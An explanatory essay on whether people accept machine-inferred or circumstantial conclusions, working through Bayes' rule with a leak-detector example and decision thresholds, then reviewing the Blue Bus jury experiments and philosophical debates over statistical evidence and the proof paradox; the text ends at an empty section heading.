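# Whether people accept conclusions that a machine has inferred and nobody has observed

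## What does it mean to accept a conclusion that a machine inferred and nobody observed?

Machines now draw many conclusions about things that nobody has observed. Hospital software warns of an infection before the patient feels ill, speech-analysis programs label a statement a lie although no witness contradicts it, and astronomers' algorithms infer a planet from a pattern in starlight. Somebody then has to decide whether to act on the conclusion, wait for stronger evidence, or ignore it. Courts faced this problem long before computers, because they have always had to judge cases without an eyewitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) traces the idea of using probability in such cases to the early days of probability theory, citing Bernoulli in 1713. Artificial intelligence has increased the number of such conclusions, and often reaches them by steps that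 no person can follow. It is hard to ask whether people trust these conclusions too readily or too reluctantly without some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### Observation and inference

An inferred conclusion is a claim reached by reasoning from other facts, without anyone having observed the thing claimed. The Ninth Circuit's *6.8 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, a model jury instruction for federal trials in the western United States, gives the example of a person who wakes up, sees a wet sidewalk, and concludes that it rained in the night. The person did not see the rain, and a garden hose left running could also have wet the sidewalk. Someone who had watched the rain from a window could give direct evidence, which is an observation of the fact itself, by a person or a recording, that needs little further reasoning.

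A machine can provide direct evidence or make an inference. A security camera that films the rain provides direct evidence, while a neighbour who concludes from puddles that it rained is making an inference. A good inference can be more reliable than a poor observation, and witnesses can misremember what they saw. According to the Ninth Circuit jury instruction, the law gives neither kind of evidence more weight.

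Evidence also differs in whether the event helped produce it. A weather table showing that it rains on four November nights in ten is base-rate evidence, which concerns how common something is in a group. The table would be the same whatever happened last night. The wet sidewalk is case-specific evidence, because the rain, if there was any, made it wet. Some legal scholars contest the distinction because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, all evidence places a person in some class, if only the class of people with certain facial features. That is true, but a witness's report still depends on what the witness saw, unlike the weather table. Ordinary people seem to care about the difference. Even when they think two bodies of evidence make an event equally probable, they impose liability less often on the base-rate evidence, a pattern known as the Wells effect.

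A machine can draw three kinds of conclusions about a house's water pipes. The first is a score based on group membership. An insurer's program may give the house a high leak score because its pipes are sixty years old and run through clay, and every house on the street with the same pipes gets that score, whether or not it has a leak. The second is a reading of a trace that an event left. A listening device may pick up the hiss of water escaping under the kitchen floor. The third is a forecast. A program may calculate that a pipe will burst in January. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) makes a related distinction between predictions and retrodictions, in which scientists run a simulation backwards to find what could have led to the present state of a system.

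The kind of conclusion determines what direct evidence is available. Anyone willing to lift the floor can check the source of the hiss today, but nobody can observe January's burst in October, and a householder who replaces the pipe before January will never learn whether the forecast was right. Real products often combine the three kinds. A clinical alert that fires before a doctor can see anything wrong may draw on the patient's age, which is group information, and on falling blood pressure, which is a trace. It may be unclear whether the alert reports an infection already under way or predicts one.

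### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a detector reports a leak under a floor. Leaks are present in 2% of the places where people use the detector. It catches 90% of leaks and raises a false alarm for 5% of intact pipes. Many people would guess that a leak is very likely.

Counting cases gives a different answer. Among 1,000 checks there are 20 leaks, and the detector catches 18. There are also 980 sound pipes, and 5% of those, or 49, set it off as well. That makes 67 alarms, of which 18 are real. Bayes' rule puts the same count into probabilities (the upright bar means "given"):

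P(leak | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%

The rule has a second form, which is easier to use when evidence accumulates. It works with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds afterwards = likelihood ratio × odds before

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For this alarm it is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. The odds of a leak before the alarm were 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying them by 18 gives 18 to 49, which is a probability of 18/67, or 27% again. The base-rate evidence (the 2%) sets the starting odds, and the case-specific evidence (the alarm) multiplies them. In a district of old iron pipes where 20% of checks find a leak, an alarm from the same detector would make a leak 82% probable.

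Lawyers have names for two well-known ways to get this wrong. The prosecutor's fallacy would mistake the 5% chance that a sound pipe triggers an alarm for a 5% chance that this pipe is sound, and so put the probability of a leak at 95%. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a suspect's blood matches blood from a crime scene, and 5% of unconnected people would match by coincidence. If the suspect had a 1% probability of being the source before the match, the match raises it to about 17%. The defence attorney's fallacy undervalues the evidence instead. A householder would commit it by concluding that this alarm is worthless because most alarms are false, although it has made a leak about thirteen times as probable.

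If a second detector's errors are independent of the first's, its alarm raises the odds of a leak by another factor of 18, from 18:49 to 324:49, which is a probability of 87%. But suppose a humming boiler pump set off the first alarm, and half of the leak-free pipes that fooled the first detector would also fool the second. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.90 / 0.50, and the probability rises to about 40%. If everything that fools one detector fools the other, and both catch the same leaks, the second alarm adds nothing. The Encyclopedia gives the example of two cameras pointed at the same spot. If a lookalike walks past, both record him, so the second film is no further evidence that the defendant was there. In the trial of Sally Clark, a British mother whose two infant sons had died, a paediatrician squared a 1 in 8,543 chance of sudden infant death to reach 1 in 73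 million, as if nothing in a family's genes or surroundings could link the deaths. The court convicted her, and an appeal later reversed the conviction.

### When to dig

None of these percentages settles what the householder should do. That depends on what each mistake would cost her. Say that digging up a sound floor costs 1 unit, and that leaving a real leak alone costs 9 in rot and ruined plaster. (These are the costs of being wrong; a real leak needs a repair either way.) If the probability of a leak is p, digging carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1 and leaving the floor alone carries an expected cost of p × 9. Digging is the better choice when

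(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm < p × cost of a miss

and rearranging gives the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

| Evidence so far | Probability of a leak | Expected cost of digging | Expected cost of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
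| One alarm | 27% | 0.73 | 2.42 |
| An alarm, then silence from an independent detector | 4% | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Two independent alarms | 87% | 0.13 | 7.82 |

She is right to dig after one alarm, even though nearly three times out of four the pipe will be sound and she will find dry earth.

If the pipe instead runs under a Roman mosaic, and a needless hole is nine times as bad as a missed leak, the threshold is 90%, and even two independent alarms do not make a leak likely enough to justify digging. The Encyclopedia derives the criminal standard of proof in the same way. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only above 90%, while in a civil case with equally bad errors the threshold is 50%. This simple version ignores the benefits of correct decisions. Including them can change the threshold but not the reasoning.

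So far the householder could only dig or do nothing, but often she can also look first. Suppose that for 0.2 units a plumber can pass a small camera under the kitchen floor and see for certain whether water is escaping. Looking is the cheapest course whenever the probability of a leak is between about 2.2% and 80%. Before any alarm, looking isn't quite worth the money. After one alarm, it is clearly better than either doing nothing or digging straight away. After two independent alarms, it is no longer worth the money, because the camera is too unlikely to show anything that would change her decision. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, described the same structure for physicians, who should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold and treat without further testing above a "test-treatment" threshold.

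Direct evidence can also take time to appear. If there is no camera and the only direct evidence would be a damp patch on the wall, waiting costs no money but lets any real leak continue. With the original costs and a 27% probability of a leak, waiting is better than digging only if the extra damage before the patch appears stays below about 2.7 units, or 30% of the damage from a leak that nobody ever repairs.

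### Believing, accepting and relying

The householder who digs after one alarm acts as if the pipe leaks, though if she is sensible, she believes that it probably doesn't. Philosophers call this acceptance and distinguish it from belief. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* describes belief as a state that forms more or less automatically in response to evidence, and acceptance as a choice to use a claim as a premise in reasoning and action. Soter gives the example of a lawyer who accepts her client's innocence for the length of the trial while believing him guilty, and who need not accept it at brunch with her friends. A person can therefore accept a claim in one setting and not in another, which would be very odd for a belief.

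Here, acceptance means treating a conclusion as settled enough to assert it or act on it. A person can also have enough evidence to act on a conclusion but not to assert it. One alarm is enough for the householder to lift the floor, but she would be wrong to tell a buyer that the house has a leak. In a questionnaire, how probable a conclusion is, whether it is true, and what the respondent would do about it are three different questions, and there is no reason to expect the answers to agree.

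Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, asked whether a jury's verdict ought to express belief or acceptance. For criminal trials, Ho (2025), in *Should We Be Convicting People We Don't Believe to Be Guilty?*, answers that the judge must decide whether the evidence before the court, used according to the law's rules, would justify believing that the accused is guilty. The law does not require the judge to hold that belief personally. A judge convinced of guilt by a newspaper report may still have to acquit.

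Reliance means changing one's own answer or action to match a machine's output. It is narrower than acceptance and easier to measure. A driver relies on a navigation app if she meant to take the bridge but takes the tunnel because the app recommends it. If she was going to take the tunnel anyway, she has not relied on the app, however much she trusts it.

### When nobody can follow the steps

A system is opaque when its users cannot follow or check the steps from input to output. Airports act on a sniffer dog's signal, for example, even though neither the handler nor anyone else can trace how the smell led the dog to sit down beside a suitcase. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds the condition that the person responsible for the decision cannot survey the steps soon enough for it to matter. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine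 thinks*, distinguished three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, users' lack of technical training, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms themselves. A court order might end the secrecy, but it would do little to make the algorithms easier to follow.

Instead of an explanation, the handler has the dog's track record, which is its measured rate of right and wrong conclusions on past cases where the truth became known. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) builds a theory of justification on this idea, called computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time, whether or not anyone can retrace how it produced this one. Durán thinks a good score is not enough, and he asks for further signs of reliability, such as sound scientific practice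 and scrutiny by experts in the field. He gives the example of a program that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals by facial features. It scored about 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect separation, but Durán holds that its makers still had no justification for calling anyone a criminal based on a face.

The arithmetic in the pipe example gives another reason for caution. About 40% of the people in those photographs had convictions or were wanted by the police. In a crowd where that share is far smaller, a classifier with the same error rates would be wrong about a much larger share of the people it flagged. A track record also applies only to the version of the system that produced it, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) examines what happens when developers keep updating a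 model that people already use. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that judging a model by its track record evaluates its overall performance rather than individual decisions, and that the people subject to those decisions can't reasonably be expected to check the record themselves.

### Two ways to go wrong

People can err by rejecting a reliable inference or by accepting an unreliable one. The householder makes the first mistake if she knows the detector's record and has no quick way to check for a leak, but still refuses to dig until water comes through the wall. She makes the second if she digs up the mosaic after a single alarm, or trusts a detector that nobody has ever tested. Her choice may have been reasonable even if she digs and finds dry earth, or waits and later learns there was a leak. To judge it, we would need to know how often the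 detector is right in houses like hers and how much harm each kind of error would have done her. How often people follow a machine's advice doesn't show by itself whether they are making either mistake.

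## Do people discount inferred evidence when no machine is involved?

People often discount inferred evidence even when no machine is involved, at least when deciding whether to punish someone or make them pay damages. The habit is much older than the experiments on it. *The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence* (Heller, 2006) opens with a case from the Talmud in which witnesses chase a man into a ruin and find him holding a bloody sword beside a dying victim. The judge tells them that they saw nothing, because classical Jewish law required two eyewitnesses to the crime to convict. Maimonides defended the rule by arguing that it is better to acquit a thousand guilty people than to put one innocent person to death. In the formula for the decision threshold, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 rules out conviction when the probability of guilt is below 99.9%. But eyewitness testimony often falls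 short of 99.9% too, so although a high threshold explains why a court would be slow to convict, it doesn't explain why the court would accept eyewitness testimony and reject an inference from the bloody sword.

To test whether people today share that preference, an experimenter has to make two bodies of evidence equally strong and see whether the verdicts still differ.

### The Blue Bus cases

The psychologist Gary Wells used an invented lawsuit in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992). A bus swerves and kills Mrs Prob's dog. She is colour-blind and cannot say what colour the bus was. Only two bus companies use the road, and she sues one of them, the Blue Bus Company. Some participants learned that this company accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road. Others heard from an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes' drive away, who had written "blue bus" in his log ten minutes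 before the accident. Another witness testified that the attendant's entries were wrong 20% of the time.

On average, both groups put the probability that a blue bus killed the dog at about 80%. But only 8.2% of people given the traffic figures found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of those given the log. A juror who thinks a claim is 80% probable and applies the civil threshold of 50% should find for Mrs Prob in either version.

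If a blue bus were responsible in 800 of 1,000 such lawsuits, a court that always held the company liable would make 200 mistakes. A court that found liability as often as Wells's participants did, but could not tell true claims from false ones, would make about 397 mistakes with the log and about 751 with the traffic figures. Nearly all of the 751 would be refusals to compensate owners whose dogs a blue bus had killed. But the court that always found liability would make the Blue Bus Company pay for every dog killed by a grey bus. Philosophers disagree about whether that unfairness justifies the refusals.

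The attendant saw a bus somewhere else ten minutes before the accident, so a juror has to infer from the log what happened on the road. Both groups were therefore judging an inferred conclusion, and Wells compared base-rate evidence with case-specific evidence. His result shows that people are wary of base-rate evidence, but it leaves open whether they are also wary of inference itself.

### When somebody would have to be wrong

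Wells explained the gap by what he called fact-to-evidence reasoning. He argued that evidence persuades people only if their view of what happened affects whether they believe the evidence is accurate. If a juror supposes that a grey bus killed the dog, the log entry would almost certainly be a mistake. The traffic figures could still be accurate, because they would have been the same whichever bus hit the dog.

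Two further versions of the case separate this idea from the simpler one that people want a trace of the event itself. In one, an official takes prints of the tyre tracks on the dog and reports that they match 80% of the Blue Bus Company's buses and 20% of the other company's. In the other, the official says he used a tyre-matching technique that is right 80% of the time, and that he believes a particular blue bus was responsible.

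| Evidence against the Blue Bus Company | Did the accident help produce it? | Would someone be wrong if a grey bus did it? | Verdicts in Wells's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs 80% of the traffic | No | No | 8.2% liable |
| Tyre prints match 80% of its buses and 20% of its rival's | Yes | No | Mostly not liable |
| An official believes it was a blue bus, using a technique that is right 80% of the time | Yes | Yes | Mostly liable |
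| A log that is right 80% of the time records a blue bus | No, but it records a bus near the scene | Yes | 67.1% liable |

If each company has ten buses, the tyre prints match eight blue ones and two grey ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as for the log (0.80 / 0.20). Unlike the log, the prints are also a physical trace left by the bus itself. Yet most people would not find liability based on the prints, apparently because a grey bus could have left them without making anybody's testimony false. Participants seem to have wanted someone to commit to a claim about this particular bus.

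### Smaller gaps in later experiments

Participants may refuse to find liability because they don't understand the civil standard of proof. To address this, Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, an undergraduate thesis at Ohio State University, told 152 psychology students to rule for whichever side had more than 50% of the evidence, then gave them a one-question quiz on the definition. Tripp removed the quarter who failed the quiz and 22 more who failed a memory check. Among the remaining 92, 44% of those who read about the log found the company liable, compared with 24% of those who read about the tyre prints.

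These percentages combine versions in which the evidence pointed to a blue bus with a strength of 80% and versions with a strength of only 40%. In the 80% versions, the students with the tyre prints gave a higher average probability than those with the log (77% against 69%) but found liability less often. That difference in verdicts was not statistically significant, with about a dozen students in each group, so the thesis adds only a little support for Wells.

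There is also a hint of the opposite error in the 40% versions. An attendant who gets the colour right only 40% of the time is usually wrong, so a log entry of "blue bus" is evidence for a grey one. Between 22% and 33% of the students who read about him still found the Blue Bus Company liable. Some of them may have responded to what he wrote and paid little attention to how often he was right.

More recent online experiments with American adults have found a gap in the same direction, but never as large as in 1992. The 1992 gap, between 8.2% and 67.1%, is therefore best treated as the upper end of what the bus case produces.

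### Imagining the other bus

*Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) compares several explanations for why people discount statistical evidence. One is that people prefer to base their beliefs on another person's. To test this, the experimenters had a computer program, instead of a witness, conclude that the Blue Bus Company was responsible. According to Tripp, participants accepted the program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's. So the lack of a human source does not explain why people discount the traffic figures.

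The explanation that did best was that people may be reluctant to find someone liable when they can easily imagine the event happening another way. The traffic figures make this easy, because one vehicle in five on that road belongs to the rival company. Someone who has only the log must imagine an attendant looking at a grey bus and writing "blue". The two possibilities are equally probable, but the second is harder to imagine.

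Niedermeier and colleagues tested this by adding a cross-examination. The official again testified that he believed a blue bus was responsible, but now he admitted to the defence that it could have been a grey one. Participants gave the same probability as before, but fewer found the company liable. Wells's proposal does not predict this drop, because the official would still have been wrong if a grey bus had hit the dog. The experimenters also asked participants to rate, on an 11-point scale, how easily they could imagine a grey bus running over the dog. Those who found it easier were less likely to find the company liable. But these ratings accounted for only part of the difference in verdicts, so either the scale is a crude measure of imagination or something else also affected the verdicts.

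Sykes and Johnson proposed a related explanation in the same year, that verdicts depend on how surprised a person would be to learn that the less probable bus had killed the dog. Tripp reports that, in their results, surprise helped to explain verdicts when a witness said he believed the Blue Bus Company was responsible, but not when participants had only the statistics, which is the case that most needs explaining.

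Heller applied the idea about imagination to real trials. An eyewitness tells one story, in which the defendant commits the crime. A juror can fit a fingerprint on a window into several stories, including one in which the defendant leaned on the window the day before. If jurors acquit when they can imagine that the defendant is innocent, they would reject strong fingerprint evidence because an innocent story comes easily to mind, and accept weak eyewitness testimony because nothing prompts them to think of one.

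### Is it that people don't think it's likely, or that they don't think it's fair?

A simpler objection to all of these explanations is that the participants who wrote "80%" may not have believed it. As Tripp points out, they could easily have copied the number from the text in front of them. If they privately thought the traffic figures were much weaker evidence than that, their verdicts would not conflict with their beliefs.

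Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes, in *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making* (2012), found signs that the conflict is real. They added a witness whom cross-examination had shown to be unreliable, so his testimony should have made no difference. It changed verdicts but not the probabilities that people gave. They also asked participants whether it would be unfair to blame the Blue Bus Company based on what was likely, without proof that it was directly involved. Those who said it would be unfair were much more likely to find for the company. This is a correlation, and some may have said so to justify a verdict they had already reached. Still, many participants said that a high probability was not enough.

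Some of the participants' probability estimates also didn't make sense. When the experimenters added evidence that the grey company was not responsible, people judged a blue bus less likely to have hit the dog, although it should have become more likely because only two companies used the road. People in the same experiment may weigh evidence wrongly or object to using it, and a verdict alone doesn't show which happened.

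In *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?* (2015), Friedman and Turri asked people whether characters with true beliefs knew what they believed. People credited knowledge less often when the belief rested on probabilistic evidence than when the character had perceived the fact. They did not regard the probabilistic beliefs as unjustified, and the possibility of error did not explain their answers. They credited knowledge more often when the probabilities concerned the particular case rather than the group it belonged to. In later experiments, Turri, Friedman and Keefner found that judgments about knowledge helped to explain verdicts in cases like that of the bus, but judgments about certainty did not. Participants may be treating a finding of liability as something like an assertion that the company did it, and people usually expect someone who asserts a thing to know it.

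### Inference without the statistics

None of this shows that people discount inference when the evidence is about the particular case. Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for flooding a flat by leaving the bath running. In one version, a neighbour looked in and saw the tenant walk away from the running tap. In another, nobody saw anything, but the water meter shows a steady flow that began just after the tenant came home and continued after he went out. Suppose also that each kind of evidence is right 95% of the time. The meter reading is evidence about this tenant rather than a statistic about tenants in general, and it would have been different if he had turned off the tap. People who discount only base-rate evidence should therefore treat the two versions alike.

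*Seeing is Believing* (Zamir, Ritov and Teichman, 2014) reports four experiments on this kind of difference. The experiments controlled for three things that might make people resist circumstantial evidence: that people think it makes guilt less probable than direct evidence does, that some of it is statistical, and that direct evidence more easily excludes rival accounts of what happened. Participants were still less willing to impose liability when the facts were inferred. Zamir and colleagues call this remaining reluctance the anti-inference bias. Their controls bear on both the objection that people copy down probabilities they don't believe and the explanation based on imagination. They claim to have shown that the earlier explanations are incomplete, but not to have refuted them.

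In a later comparison of laypeople, law students, prosecutors and defence lawyers, the bias affected all four groups to a similar degree. Only the legal professionals resisted the influence of an irrelevant number.

In seven further experiments, reported in *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence*, Zamir, Harlev and Ritov (2016) looked for conditions that would weaken the bias against such evidence. The clearest was having participants decide whether to confer a benefit instead of whether to impose liability, which made the bias significantly smaller. The researchers connect this with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Taking money from someone on the basis of an inference may feel worse than declining to give it.

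The experiments found no link between the severity of the sanction and people's reluctance to rely on inferred evidence, though one might expect people to insist more on direct evidence when the penalty is harsh. A harsher sanction need not raise the threshold of proof. If it makes a wrongful finding twice as bad, and the seriousness of the underlying wrong makes a mistaken acquittal twice as bad too, the threshold stays the same. Even if the threshold does rise, it rises for direct evidence as well, so it can't explain why someone would accept the neighbour's word and reject the meter when both make the conclusion equally probable.

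Simple attempts to correct the bias also failed. Zamir and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from people's sense of what is right rather than from misjudging probability, and that people are at least partly aware of it. This agrees with what Arkes and colleagues' participants said about fairness. If the conclusion is correct, explaining the arithmetic to a reluctant juror will probably not help much, because the juror may already accept it.

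### When physical evidence outweighs a witness

A different experiment appears to contradict all this. In *Modelling the effects of crime type and evidence on judgments about guilt* (Pearson, Law and colleagues, 2018), about 600 American adults recruited online read short descriptions of 33 crimes, each with a random combination of evidence. Some cases included DNA, some included other physical evidence such as fibres or fingerprints, and some included neither. An eyewitness might also have identified the accused, and the accused might have a criminal record. Participants rated the strength of each case from 0 to 100.

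Physical evidence raised the rating by about 30 points, and an eyewitness raised it by roughly 20. Fingerprints and DNA are usually circumstantial evidence, while an identification by someone who saw the crime is direct evidence. Law students, practising lawyers and judges, and serving prosecutors ranked the evidence in the same order as people without legal training, so both groups gave more weight here to the inferred conclusion.

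The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different things. Wells and Zamir made the evidence equally reliable and then looked for a difference. Pearson and colleagues gave no information about reliability, so participants had to rely on what they already believed about laboratories and witnesses. Suppose a juror thinks that a DNA match is 100 times as probable if the accused is guilty as if he is innocent, and that an identification by a witness is 4 times as probable. If she started at even odds, the match alone would make her 99% sure of guilt, and the identification alone would make her 80% sure. If she reduced the 100 to 20 because the match is only an inference, it would still make her 95% sure. She would have a strong bias against inference and still give the match more weight than the identification.

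Participants also read the evidence as a short statement connecting the accused with the crime, rather than as a report that a fibre matched 80% of one manufacturer's coats. Somebody had already drawn part of the inference, and participants had only to accept it. This makes the evidence much closer to the official's belief that a blue bus was responsible than to the tyre prints.

The ratings also may not show whether people would discount the evidence when reaching a verdict. In the bus cases, the discount appears when people decide, but hardly at all when they say how probable something is. Pearson and colleagues did ask some participants to choose between guilty and not guilty, and higher ratings went with more guilty choices. But that relationship was measured across all the answers together, so it could hold even if a rating of 80 led to fewer convictions when it rested on a fingerprint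 than on a witness.

The results for previous convictions look rather like the Wells effect. A previous conviction is base-rate evidence, since it was on the record before this crime. It added about 10 points if the earlier crime was related and about 5 if it was not, much less than lawyers generally expect. Participants may have been discounting it, or they may have judged correctly that it was weak. We can't tell which from the ratings, because there is no true reliability to compare them with.

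Over-acceptance is easier to identify in this experiment. Participants, including the lawyers and prosecutors, gave fingerprints and fibres about the same weight as DNA, although scientific reviews have found much better support for DNA identification than for the other methods. Online participants also gave the accusation alone about 20 points in the average case, about as much as they gave an eyewitness. The legally trained groups gave it close to none.

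Heller had argued that jurors do the reverse, undervaluing DNA and fingerprints and overvaluing witnesses and confessions. He cites findings that eyewitness identifications are mistaken more than 58% of the time and DNA matches less than 1% of the time, and that problems with direct evidence caused 68% of the false convictions in a well-known collection of cases, against 9% for circumstantial evidence. But if prosecutors relied on witnesses and confessions far more often than on forensic traces, direct evidence would dominate a list of false convictions even if it were just as reliable. The way evidence is presented may explain part of the disagreement over how jurors weigh it. In one study that Heller describes, two thirds of mock jurors misunderstood blood evidence in a way that made it seem much weaker than it was. Pearson and colleagues gave their participants no figures to misunderstand,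 and they cite earlier research in which jurors gave forensic conclusions too much weight unless someone told them about the possible errors.

### What an invented lawsuit can establish

The bus cases are useful because two groups read almost the same story. If readers get a version at random and the versions differ only in the evidence, then the evidence caused the difference in verdicts. Real trials don't offer that comparison, because trials with a witness differ from trials without one in many other ways.

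The experimenter has already made most of the judgments a juror would have to make. Participants learn that the log is right 80% of the time and have no reason to doubt it. Outside an experiment, somebody has to estimate how often the log is right, and the people who treated fibres like DNA show how wrong such an estimate can be. Readers of the bus case may also wonder why Mrs Prob's lawyer didn't ask either company for its timetable. Participants read alone for a few minutes, with no other jurors to argue with, and no real company loses money.

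Pearson and colleagues concede that their online participants do not represent actual jurors, and that reading about 33 crimes in a row is very different from sitting through one trial. But some of their results can be compared with studies of actual criminal cases, which also found that previous convictions have a moderate effect that matters most when the other evidence is ambiguous. There are fewer real results to compare with the bus case, because it began as a hypothetical that legal scholars used to show why statistics alone are a poor basis for a verdict.

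Participants in these experiments give a single verdict and never find out what colour the bus was, so they can't learn how far to trust the evidence. Someone who uses the same source of inferred conclusions every week, and often learns whether it was right, might come to trust it more than Wells's participants trusted the traffic figures, or much less.

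## Is it reasonable to ask for more than a high probability?

It can be reasonable to ask for more than a high probability when deciding whether to punish someone or take their money, but the best reason for doing so does not apply to every decision. Many lawyers would agree with the people who refused to hold the Blue Bus Company liable when the probability was 80%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a minority of legal scholars think of proof in terms of probability. The majority have to explain what proof requires beyond a high probability, and why that is worth having.

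### The rodeo

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo where 499 people paid for admission but the organisers counted 1,000 in the seats. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a spectator called A paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501. A civil claim need only be more probable than not, so the organisers should win a case against A. But they could bring the same case against every other spectator and collect 1,000 admission fees, despite admitting that 499 people had already paid.

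Cohen concluded that courts do not use ordinary probability. The probability that A paid and the probability that he didn't must add up to 1, so any weakness in one side's case strengthens the other's. Cohen wanted courts to compare how strong a case each side has built, which allows both cases to be weak. The organisers have built almost no case against A in particular, so they should lose even though he has no evidence that he paid.

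The example is persuasive partly because its margin is narrow. A court that found against all 1,000 spectators would make 499 mistakes, and one that found for all of them would make 501. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, use a version in which only ten of a thousand people bought tickets, so finding against everyone would make 10 mistakes and finding for everyone would make 990. Most people would still object to convicting one of the crowd, John, on the head count alone, though they would accept a videotape of him on the fence that had the same chance of being wrong, a puzzle known as the proof paradox. Anyone defending the objection has to find a difference between the tape and the head count other than probability, and show that it justifies the extra mistakes.

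### A causal link to the event

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argued that the difference is causal. In her example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and Red Cab owns six of every ten cabs in town. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it did. Evidence can also concern a cause of the accident, such as a drunken party that Red Cab gave its drivers that evening. The evidence and the accident can also share a cause. If a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on, its driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the taxis has none of these connections with the accident.

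Thomson did not object to evidence just because it was statistical. For example, if a firm's workforce has a very different racial mix from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the firm's rejection of a particular applicant.

To show why the link matters, Thomson imagined two men who independently shoot at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. A jury that convicts Tice of murder has a 95% chance of being right, but Thomson thought it would be right only by luck. She compared the jury to someone who tells a friend "I know your lottery ticket will lose" because a great many people bought tickets. Saying "I know" gives the friend one's word and invites him to throw the ticket away. The speaker should therefore be fairly sure that something guarantees the claim, and surer still if the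 friend has a lot to lose. Jurors have a heavier responsibility, because officials will act on what they say.

Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, objects that a witness may be lying or hallucinating. The colour of the bus would then not have caused the testimony, but a court with no reason to doubt the witness would still be right to accept it. Thomson could reply that jurors need only be sufficiently confident that the causal link exists. In a civil case, she thought, they need only find it more probable than not. But the causal requirement then looks like a probability threshold applied to a different claim. Lee-Stronach (2023), in *Just probabilities*, accepts something close to that. The paper combines Thomson's analysis with formal methods of causal inference to argue that standards of proof are probability thresholds, but that a court cannot determine the probability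 from statistics alone.

### Would the evidence have been different?

Enoch and colleagues begin by comparing two women with lottery tickets. One has a one-in-a-million ticket and has not heard the result. The other has a ticket with better odds, but she has read the winning numbers in a newspaper and hers was not listed. Allowing for misprints, her chance of having won is also one in a million. Most people would say that only the newspaper reader knows she has lost. If her ticket had won, the paper would probably have printed her number, and she would not have believed she had lost. The other woman's belief rests on the odds, which would have been the same if she had won.

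Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. A finding against the Blue Bus Company based on its market share is insensitive, because the company would have had the same share if another firm's bus had caused the harm. Wells gives a similar explanation of why people resist the traffic figures, but the philosophers ask whether that resistance is justified.

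Surprisingly, they deny that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children to live under. In one, courts convict only when they know the accused is guilty. The other has less respectable grounds for its verdicts but convicts fewer innocent people. To prefer the first, they argue, would be a kind of fetishism, a charge they discuss at more length in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*

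They defend the law's caution with an argument about incentives, adapted from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's argument about evidence of bad character. Suppose John is outside the stadium, a ticket costs 20 and the fine for gatecrashing is 100. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and the court convicts everyone on that basis, John will pay 120 if he buys a ticket and 100 if he climbs the fence. Suppose instead that the court relies on a camera that gives the right answer about 98% of climbers and 98% of ticket buyers. Buying a ticket then has an expected cost of 22, and climbing has an expected cost of 98. Only the camera gives John a reason to buy a ticket, even though both kinds of evidence are right 98% of the time.

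Enoch and colleagues admit that real incentives are more complicated. John might keep a receipt. If a crime will not happen unless a particular person commits it, that person can avoid incriminating statistics by not committing it. The argument also seems to count against evidence of motive, which courts readily accept. Enoch and colleagues claim only to have found one good reason to treat base-rate evidence with more suspicion. Where the incentives do not matter, they see no practical reason to reject it, even if relying on it still feels wrong.

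Smith has a different complaint. He describes a witness with a grudge who would have blamed the Blue Bus Company whatever she saw, but did in fact see a blue bus. Her testimony is insensitive, yet a court that doesn't know about the grudge can properly rely on it. He also describes Joe, who carries a television out of a looted shop on a day when 99 of the 100 televisions leaving the shop were stolen. If Joe stole it on impulse and would otherwise have left without a television, the evidence against him is sensitive. A court still should not convict him on that evidence, and it cannot tell whether the evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether he is guilty.

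This is a serious problem for anyone who wants judges to test each verdict for sensitivity. It is less serious for the argument from incentives, which concerns the kinds of evidence a legal system should announce in advance that it will accept. Michael Pardo thinks the condition that matters in law is a rival one called safety, roughly that the belief could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*.

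### Mistakes that need an explanation

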